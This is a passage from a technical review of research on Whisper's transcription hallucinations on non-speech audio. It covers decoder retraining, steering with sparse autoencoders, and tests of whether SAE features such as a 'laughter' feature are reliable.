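The paper's abstract attributes over 75 per cent of the hallucinations to "only 3 of the 20 heads", which makes the problem sound more localised than it is. Judging by the description of the later retraining, each head number refers to one head in every decoder layer, so three numbers cover 96 of the 640 heads. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in one layer to have the same function as head 1 in another. A search over individual heads could find a smaller set.

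The researchers also describe the 12 numbers whose masking raised the rate as robust to noise. But the rate was already 99.97 per cent before masking, so only about three of the 8,732 clips had no output and could have got worse.

They then retrained the heads with these three numbers on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. This lowered the rate to 15.5 per cent with almost no change on LibriSpeech. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way cut the rate to 0.01 per cent, but the word error rate rose to 100 per cent, probably because the model learned to write nothing for any audio.

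Loops may have a different cause from stock phrases. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Whisper small inserted nearly 52,000 extra words across one collection of speech recordings when 30 per cent of each recording was masked. Of these words, 86 per cent were repetitions, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those inserted by wav2vec 2.0 without a language model. This difference suggests that Whisper's decoder produces the loops.

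Glazer and colleagues took 102 speech recordings that made Whisper loop and replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a clean recording. Replacing the output of cross-attention, through which the decoder takes in the encoder's output, stopped most of the loops. Layer 23 alone fixed 76 per cent of them, and layer 18 another 13 per cent. Replacing the output of self-attention had no measurable effect. Wang and colleagues' results for self-attention therefore probably concern a different failure. Most of the outputs in their test were short, and 55 per cent were just the word "so".

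Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's vectors instead of its heads. They collected vectors from non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text and from others that it correctly rejected. They subtracted one set from the other, pair by pair, and used a standard decomposition to find the few directions in which the pairs differed most. While the model ran, they removed those directions from each vector h:

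h ← h − α (h Bᵀ) B

The rows of B are the chosen directions, and setting α = 1 removes them completely. For large-v3, the method removed four directions out of 1,280 at layer 28 of 32. It had little effect in early decoder layers.

Averaged over three Whisper models and three sound collections, the rate fell from 31.3 to 2.4 per cent. Small and large-v3 have exactly the same starting rate on FSD50K, 21.35 per cent, so one of those figures may be a copying error. The method raises the no-speech probability, so the filter rejects more clips, including some that contain real speech. With large-v3, the filter discarded 10.5 per cent of clean LibriSpeech recordings, and the word error rate rose from 4.1 to 13.0 per cent.

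A gentler version makes the change only when the no-speech probability is already above a low threshold (0.05 for large-v3). It discarded 2.9 per cent of the clean recordings, and the average hallucination rate was 3.7 per cent.

These experiments show that hallucinations depend on particular parts of the decoder, but not that they start there. Removing something late in the decoder could block an error that began in the encoder.

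### Teaching Whisper to stop

Zolkepli retrained large-v3 with non-speech clips, including music, room tone and everyday sounds, labeled with a language token followed by an empty transcript. The model's original training may have lacked examples of this kind.

Retraining on empty transcripts alone can make a model write fewer words without making it better at detecting speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that other developers had trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3 per cent of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9 per cent for the original large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for the original.

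To prevent this, Zolkepli collected stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" and synthesized 22,845 spoken training clips of them in many languages. The model therefore had to learn to write a phrase when it was spoken and leave it out otherwise. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they received these clips. In 31 pairs, the model trained on the clips wrote words for fewer recordings without voices, and in 32 pairs it transcribed more of the phrases that were actually spoken.

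The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4 per cent), down from 26 (61.9 per cent). On 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice, the rate fell from 99.9 to 47.8 per cent. The starting rate was so high because Zolkepli chose recordings that made large-v3 write words. Recovery of real phrases rose to 82.7 per cent. The main drawback was in other languages, where the average character error rate (the share of characters transcribed wrongly) over 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent.

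Most of the retraining used adapters, small trainable matrices added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. Some models had adapters only in the attention parts, and others had them in the feed-forward parts as well. When the training data included the spoken phrases, the attention-only models still wrote words for 76 to 91 per cent of the voice-free recordings. The models with adapters in both parts did so for 24 to 81 per cent, and did better in all 15 comparisons at matched settings.

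The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain this. A model with 14.4 million across the attention and feed-forward layers lowered the rate to 69.5 per cent, while one with 62.9 million in the attention layers alone only reached 89.6 per cent. Zolkepli concludes that the feed-forward layers are where a model learns to stop.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Without the spoken phrases, the feed-forward adapters made no consistent difference and did better in only seven of the 15 comparisons. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced hallucination by retraining only attention heads, though they used different data and a different test. The part where retraining works best also may not be the part with the original fault, because a network can learn to compensate in one part for a problem in another.

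The experiment also can't separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's, because both must have had adapters. In the smallest attention-only version, each adapter has 2 × 1,280 × 8 = 20,480 parameters, so the total of 7.9 million corresponds to 384 adapters. Whisper large-v3 has exactly 384 attention matrices, with 128 in its encoder and 256 in its decoder.

### Steering the encoder

Steering at the encoder's last layer tests more directly whether the encoder matters, because it changes only what the decoder receives. Aparin and colleagues used SAEs to do this for Whisper small and large-v3 in their June 2026 study.

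They began by labelling about 62,000 non-speech clips as hallucinated or not, using their rule based on the two confidence scores. For each encoder layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a clip's SAE features. All the clips came from non-speech collections, so the classifier had to pick out the ones that made Whisper write text, rather than tell speech from non-speech. The classifiers were moderately successful, with an average area under the curve of 0.80 on new clips across all layers of large-v3, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

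The classifier gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature makes a hallucination more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. Aparin and colleagues kept the features with the largest weights in either direction, 25 for Whisper small and 10 for large-v3. In every frame, they then changed each of these features by

f_j ← f_j + α · s_j · f̄_j

Here f̄_j is the feature's average activation over a reference set, and s_j is −1 for a positive weight and +1 for a negative one. The SAE turned the altered features back into a vector for the decoder. The strength α was 3 for Whisper small and 5 for large-v3, so the shifts were several times the features' average activation. An inactive feature could become negative, far outside its normal range.

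For comparison, they also steered the raw activations without an SAE. They subtracted the average vector for clips where Whisper hallucinated from the average for the other clips, and added a multiple of the difference to every frame. The results below cover all the non-speech test clips, clean English recordings from LibriSpeech, and Chinese recordings from FLEURS, a multilingual collection.

| Model and change | Hallucination rate (%) | English word error rate (%) | Chinese character error rate (%) |
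|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.6 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
| Small, raw activations, layer 12 | 65.6 | 3.5 | 32.3 |
| Small, raw activations, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6 | 5.0 | 62.4 |
| Small, SAE features, layer 12 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 79.0 |
| Small, SAE features, layer 1 | 0.9 | 124.0 | 750.8 |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Large-v3, raw activations, layer 32 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Large-v3, SAE features, layer 32 | 29.0 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
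| Large-v3, SAE features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 59.9 |

Shifting a few SAE features in the encoder's last layer had a large effect, although the decoder was unchanged. So Whisper's scores for whether a clip is speech depend partly on how the encoder represents the clip. Aparin and colleagues also conclude that hallucination isn't purely a decoder problem. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports causal evidence for the encoder's role in other types of speech recognisers, using distorted speech.

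However, the experiment measures only the scores. A lower rate means more clips have both a high no-speech probability and low confidence in the text. The decoder may still write "thank you" for these clips, but the standard filter will now remove it.

SAE steering clearly worked better than raw steering. With large-v3, it lowered the rate much further and did less harm to English. This may not be entirely due to the SAE, because SAE steering used a classifier's weights as its direction, while raw steering used a difference between averages. Steering the raw activations along a classifier's weights would be a fairer comparison.

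A second control would be to shift 10 or 25 randomly chosen features by equally large amounts, to check that the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the encoder's output.

### The cost to real speech

Steering harmed Chinese transcription far more than English. With Whisper small, the Chinese character error rate rose from 22.0 to 79.0 per cent on FLEURS and from 27.0 to 93.0 per cent on another dataset, AISHELL-1. Aparin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their SAEs were not trained on Chinese speech and reconstruct it badly. As evidence, they report that inserting an SAE raised the Chinese error rate even without steering.

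The SAE can't be the only cause, though, because raw steering uses no SAE and also damaged Chinese transcription in Whisper small. Another possibility is that the steering directions partly represent how much a sound resembles English speech, in which case steering away from hallucination would also push Chinese towards "no speech". Comparing the no-speech probability for Chinese and English recordings before and after steering would test this.

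Steering large-v3 at layers 26 and 32 together gave the paper's headline hallucination rate of 27.3 per cent, less than two points lower than steering layer 32 alone. It also raised the word error rate from 2.1 to 3.7 per cent on LibriSpeech's clean recordings and from 4.0 to 7.6 per cent on its harder ones. The abstract describes the loss of accuracy for English as small, which is fair for layer 32 alone but not for the two layers together.

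Steering Whisper small at layer 1 cut hallucinations on non-speech to 0.9 per cent by the paper's count, but it also raised the word error rate on speech to 124 per cent. A rate that high requires the decoder to insert many words that nobody said, so the model was still producing plenty of text for speech recordings. The low count for non-speech may only mean that the model's confidence scores had collapsed. Aparin and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the last layer and used the same value at every layer, so a gentler change at layer 1 might have harmed transcription less.

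They also compare their results with those of Wang and colleagues. On UrbanSound8K, steering two layers brought the rate down to 19.9 per cent, while Wang and colleagues got 15.5 per cent by retraining. The comparison doesn't show which method works better, because one figure is based on confidence scores and the other on whether there was any output. About 4 per cent of the clips in the non-speech test set also have labels for speech, music or people, so some of the "hallucinations" may be correct transcripts.

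### The earlier steering result

Aparin and colleagues had already tried steering in *AudioSAE*, but only with Whisper small. They also ranked features by a classifier's weights, but shifted 100 of them by the same amount α, regardless of each feature's usual activation. They counted a clip as a hallucination if its no-speech probability was below 0.5, however confident Whisper was in the text.

With features chosen using FSD50K and α = 1, the average hallucination rate over MUSAN, FSD50K and WHAM! fell from 0.37 to 0.11, and the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. With α = 3, hallucinations almost disappeared, but the word error rate rose to 98.4 per cent. Features chosen using MUSAN kept the hallucination rate at 0.04 or below at α = 3, with a word error rate of 13.9 per cent, so the damage to speech recognition depends heavily on which features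 one shifts.

These rates can't be compared with those from June because the two studies count clips by different rules. A clip with a no-speech probability of 0.9 and high-confidence text counts under the later rule but not under the earlier one. For Whisper small on WHAM!, before any steering, the earlier rule gives 51 per cent and the later one 66.9 per cent. The gap is wider for FSD50K, at 27 and about 81 per cent, even though both studies removed clips labelled as speech.

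Some of the earlier improvement came from the SAE itself. According to the appendix, inserting the SAE without steering lowered the rate on WHAM! from 0.51 to 0.36, which the researchers write needs further study. Inserting the SAE had little effect on the other two collections, but the average over all three fell from 0.37 to 0.30. Steering then accounts for the drop from 0.30 to 0.11, a reduction of about 63 per cent rather than the 70 per cent in the abstract. According to the main table's caption, the unsteered column includes the SAE, but its numbers match those in the appendix for Whisper without one.

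Perhaps the SAE's reconstruction left out something in the WHAM! recordings that made Whisper more likely to detect speech. WHAM! was also part of the SAE's training data, so unfamiliar audio is an unlikely explanation.

The paper also gives two different layers for the steering. The caption of the main table puts the SAE at the twelfth and last layer, but the appendix puts all the steering experiments after the eighth. The June study found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, so anyone reproducing the result would need to know which is correct.

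### Are the steered features "noise features"?

In both studies, Aparin and colleagues chose the features by classifier weight, without first identifying any of them as features for music, noise or silence. Their steering results therefore don't show that a feature such as Sadov's laughter or siren feature causes or prevents hallucinations.

We can't tell what a feature responds to from its large weight. Some of the steered features might respond to faint voices in the background, in which case Whisper would have speech to transcribe. Others might respond to loudness, or to the start of a sound after silence. A feature can also get a large weight because it corrects for another one. For example, if one feature responds to all hissing sounds and a second only to running water, the classifier could use the second to cancel the first for taps and showers, even if running water has no effect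 of its own on the decoder.

Other researchers could use the published SAEs to find out what the 10 features in large-v3 respond to, by running ESC-50 clips through the model and listening to the ones that activate each feature most. They could also take a feature that passes the label search for laughter, set it to zero while Whisper processes recordings of laughter, and raise it within its normal range on other clips. This would show whether the feature affects the no-speech probability or the words that Whisper writes.

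## How far can these features be trusted?

Everyone who downloads Whisper gets the same neurons, but a feature also depends on the SAE trained on Whisper's activations, and a second SAE might not contain it. An apparent laughter feature in the encoder could depend heavily on the SAE's training audio, its random initialization, or the search that picked the feature from thousands of candidates.

### Would a second SAE contain the same features?

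Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same HuBERT activations from different random starting points. Their abstract reports that over half of the features stayed consistent. To decide whether two features match, they compared the frames in which each is active:

overlap = (frames in which both are active) / (frames in which at least one is active)

A feature counts as found again if any feature in the other SAE has an overlap above 0.5 with it. Two features that are each active in 1,000 frames must share at least 667 of them to pass this threshold. This is very unlikely by chance, since two unrelated features that are each active in 0.8 per cent of frames would typically have an overlap of about 0.004.

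The measure can also miss real agreement. Suppose coughs and sneezes are equally common, and one SAE has a single feature for both while the other has a separate feature for each. Each separate feature then has an overlap of exactly 0.5 with the shared one, so none of the three counts as found again, even though both SAEs respond to the same sounds.

The appendix gives the number of matching features, out of 6,144, for five of HuBERT's 12 layers and three kinds of audio:

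| HuBERT layer | Speech (LibriSpeech) | Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | Music (MTG-Jamendo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) |

Only three of the 15 figures are above half. All three are from layers 10 and 12, and none is for everyday sounds. The abstract's claim is therefore true of HuBERT's late layers on speech, but not of HuBERT in general.

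The low figures may understate how well the features match, because a feature that is never active can't match anything. Aparin and colleagues report that at least twice as many features as dimensions were always in use, which means at least 1,536 for HuBERT base. If only that many were in use at layer 1, the 419 matches on speech would be 27 per cent of them. The FSD50K sample is also small, at a reported 74,700 frames (about 25 minutes), so it may contain very few examples of any one sound.

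The 30 per cent for everyday sounds at layer 12 covers the whole dictionary, including vowel features that happen to be active during a dog bark, so it isn't the share of non-speech features that recur. These figures don't show whether a laughter feature, for example, appears in every SAE or in only one.

For Whisper, the paper compares the finished SAE only with the same SAE halfway through training, after 100,000 of its 200,000 steps, and not with an SAE trained from another seed. At layer 12, 76 per cent of features matched on speech and 42 per cent on everyday sounds. Two stages of one training run should agree more than two separate runs, and they did in HuBERT, where the halfway comparison at layer 12 gave 2,919 matches on everyday sounds and the seed comparison gave 1,826. If Whisper's 42 per cent shrank in the same proportion, about 27 per cent of its features would recur across seeds.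 This is only a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth than the abstract's "over 50%".

### Almost no matches between HuBERT and Whisper

Features from HuBERT rarely matched features from Whisper. At layer 12, there were 180 matches on speech (3 per cent), 13 on everyday sounds (0.2 per cent) and 6 on music (0.1 per cent). Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training tasks and data, which is reasonable.

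But both models had features that passed the label search for laughter. The search requires two features to pick out roughly the same clips, whereas the overlap measure requires them to be active in the same 20-millisecond frames. If one laughter feature responded to the voiced bursts in a laugh and another to the breaths between them, both could pass the search without overlapping.

Timing could also reduce the matches. Suppose two features respond to the same sound for L frames in a row, but one encoder's frames are shifted by one. The overlap is then

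(L − 1) / (L + 1)

which is above 0.5 only if L is greater than 3. Any feature that is active for 60 milliseconds or less at a time would fail. The paper doesn't mention checking for such a shift. It would matter more for clicks and short consonants than for a siren or a held note, so it probably doesn't explain why there were even fewer matches on everyday sounds and music than on speech.

The near-absence of matches is therefore good evidence that the two dictionaries divide up sound differently, but weak evidence that the encoders represent different sounds. A feature number or label from HuBERT may have no counterpart in Whisper.

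### Features that stop responding in noise

Most examples of non-speech features come from fairly clean clips. Batra and colleagues audited seven audio encoders and found few features specific to one sound in the speech encoders. When they corrupted the audio in controlled ways, Whisper small's vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the SAE features that a classifier relied on stopped activating, and the classifier's score fell the most for this encoder.

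These two results are compatible because one feature usually contributes only a small part of a vector. Suppose a frame's vector has length 10, and a laughter feature contributes a component of length 2 at right angles to everything else. If noise removes that component completely, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is

96 / (10 × √96) = 0.98

By that measure the vector has barely changed, even though the laughter component is gone. A stable embedding therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular feature is stable.

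A feature may also fail to activate because of the SAE. As with faint breaths, stronger activations from background noise could keep the laughter feature out of the SAE's selection, even if the encoder still represents the laugh just as well. Testing a linear probe on the encoder's original vectors, with the same corruption, would help to show whether the SAE or the encoder is responsible.

Speech encoders spread the evidence for a sound over many features, while CLAP-HTSAT, the encoder trained on captions, relies on only about eight. Losing a few features should therefore do little harm to a speech encoder. But spreading the evidence helps only if the features fail independently, and noise may suppress many of them at once.

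Aparin and colleagues added noise to the audio for their SAEs with a probability of 5 per cent, and music with a probability of 2.5 per cent. It is unclear whether this was enough to make the features robust. Anyone who wants to use a laughter feature as a detector in a noisy café should test it there first.

### How well do partly random dictionaries do?

A more basic worry is that a dictionary of random directions might produce equally convincing features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds. The first kept the decoder's directions (the columns of W_dec) fixed at random values. The second let these directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The third kept the encoder's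 weights (W_enc) fixed at random values, so training could adjust a feature's threshold but not the direction that activated it.

These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK, the type of SAE that Aparin and colleagues used:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
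| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how accurately the features reconstruct the model's activations, and a perfect score is 1. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others, for instance placing Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

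A language model also wrote a description of each feature, then used the description in a second call to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90 per cent accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the SAE whose feature directions were kept near their random starting values. So a feature can get a sensible label even when training can move its direction only a limited distance from a random start.

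The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. For each test, the abstract reports the result from whichever restricted dictionary did best, and no single one did best on every test. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that value. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so training could give each entry a large learned component. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to lie within 0.8 of a true feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.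 The two fully fixed baselines are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

Even so, their probing scores are a reason not to trust a feature just because it picks out the right clips. With enough random directions, some will separate laughter from other sounds by luck. Suppose laughter and other clips are ten standard deviations apart along the best possible direction, and each group varies equally in all directions. In 768 dimensions, the best of 6,144 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.13 with that direction, which leaves a gap of 1.3 standard deviations. If the activations varied in only 50 dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.5 and the gap about five standard deviations, enough to sort the clips almost perfectly.

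Nobody seems to have run this check on an audio encoder. The only test outside language in Korznikov and colleagues' paper is a visual comparison on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where the trained features were not always clearly better than random ones. Aparin and colleagues compared their top-ranked features with randomly selected ones, but both sets came from the same trained dictionary. That tests how well the features were ranked, not whether a random dictionary would have done as well.

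### Rare sounds and missing features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built each vector of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 feature directions, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely recovered only three directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as one would expect in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent, and the other three types of SAE recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. The recovered directions were nearly always the most common ones.

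If a dictionary lacks a feature for a rare sound, such as a kettle's whistle, the encoder may therefore still represent that sound.

TopK's advantage on the artificial task does not establish that Sadov's TopK features for laughter and sirens are more reliable than Aparin and colleagues' BatchTopK ones. The advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK dictionaries again came close to the trained one. The artificial task was also harder in one respect, since it had 32 true directions per dimension, whereas Aparin and colleagues' SAEs have eight entries per dimension, and nobody knows how many directions Whisper uses.

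### What can SAE users say in reply?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. People who use SAEs on speech encoders have several replies, and the seed comparison is perhaps the best, although Aparin and colleagues didn't design it for this purpose.

After 5 per cent of training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed its inputs almost as well as it did at the end, but most of its dictionary directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. If HuBERT's SAEs had stayed that close to their starting values, two seeds should have produced largely different dictionaries. But at layer 10, 70 per cent of features matched across seeds on speech, so both SAEs must have learned similar features from HuBERT's activations. This argument is much weaker for everyday sounds and hardly applies at layer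 1. It would also help to know how often two partly random dictionaries match.

A labelled search adds a standard that doesn't depend on the SAE. If a feature identifies laughter in new recordings with an F1 of 0.9, it is a good laughter detector, even if its direction started out random. But a random dictionary might well reach an F1 just above 0.5, the threshold in *AudioSAE*.

Steering adds evidence that a direction affects the output. In Whisper, shifting SAE features reduced hallucinations by far more than shifting the raw activations did. That may be enough for an engineer who wants fewer invented transcripts, but it is weaker evidence that the SAE found the encoder's own units, because a partly random dictionary did as well as a trained one at causal editing in Gemma. The SAE made little difference to detecting hallucinations. Aparin and colleagues report in their June study that classifiers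 on raw activations had an average area under the curve of 0.76 for Whisper small and 0.77 for large-v3, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for classifiers on SAE features.

### Testing a laughter feature

The first test of a claimed laughter feature in Whisper small is whether it still works on recordings that weren't used to choose it, preferably from a different collection. In the June study, a classifier trained on MUSAN's noise recordings used Whisper small's SAE features to predict hallucinations. It scored 0.72 on held-out MUSAN recordings but 0.49 on WHAM!, no better than guessing. A laughter feature chosen on one collection could also fail on another.

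Loudness could also explain why a feature appears to detect laughter, because laughs are often louder than the talk around them. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Whisper's embeddings predicts a recording's loudness with an R² of 0.97, accounting for 97 per cent of the variation. This was the best linear result of any model in the study. The test clips should all have the same loudness, and a second test should play the same laugh at several levels. The clips without laughter should include coughs, crying and wordless singing as well as silence and ordinary speech.

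The feature should then be compared with the best candidates that the same search finds among Whisper's own neurons, in an SAE with a random encoder, and in an SAE trained on a Whisper with random weights. The second comparison shows how much the SAE's training contributed, and the third shows how much Whisper's did. The third matters because, as Korznikov and colleagues note, earlier work found apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights.

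Training several new SAEs with different seeds would show whether the laughter feature recurs. It would be better to measure overlap only on laughter clips, and to count cases where a single feature in one SAE is split into two in another. Mixing the laughter with traffic and background conversation would show whether the feature still responds to it in noise.

To claim that Whisper uses the feature, one would also have to change it within its normal range and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to random features. The baseline should be the model with the SAE already inserted, because insertion alone can change the output. With large-v3, inserting an SAE without steering raised the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings from 2.1 to 6.6 per cent, averaged over layers, and lowered the hallucination rate from 86.9 to 78.7 per cent.

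No published non-speech feature in a speech encoder seems to have passed all of these tests. The computing required is probably not the reason. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for Gemma on 500 million vectors in about 12 hours on one GPU. Aparin and colleagues trained on the same number of vectors, and their SAEs for Whisper small have about a thirty-sixth as many weights.

If the laughter feature did no better than one from a random dictionary, Whisper's activations would still contain information about laughter, because linear probes can detect it without an SAE. But there would be no good reason to think the encoder represents laughter as a separate unit.
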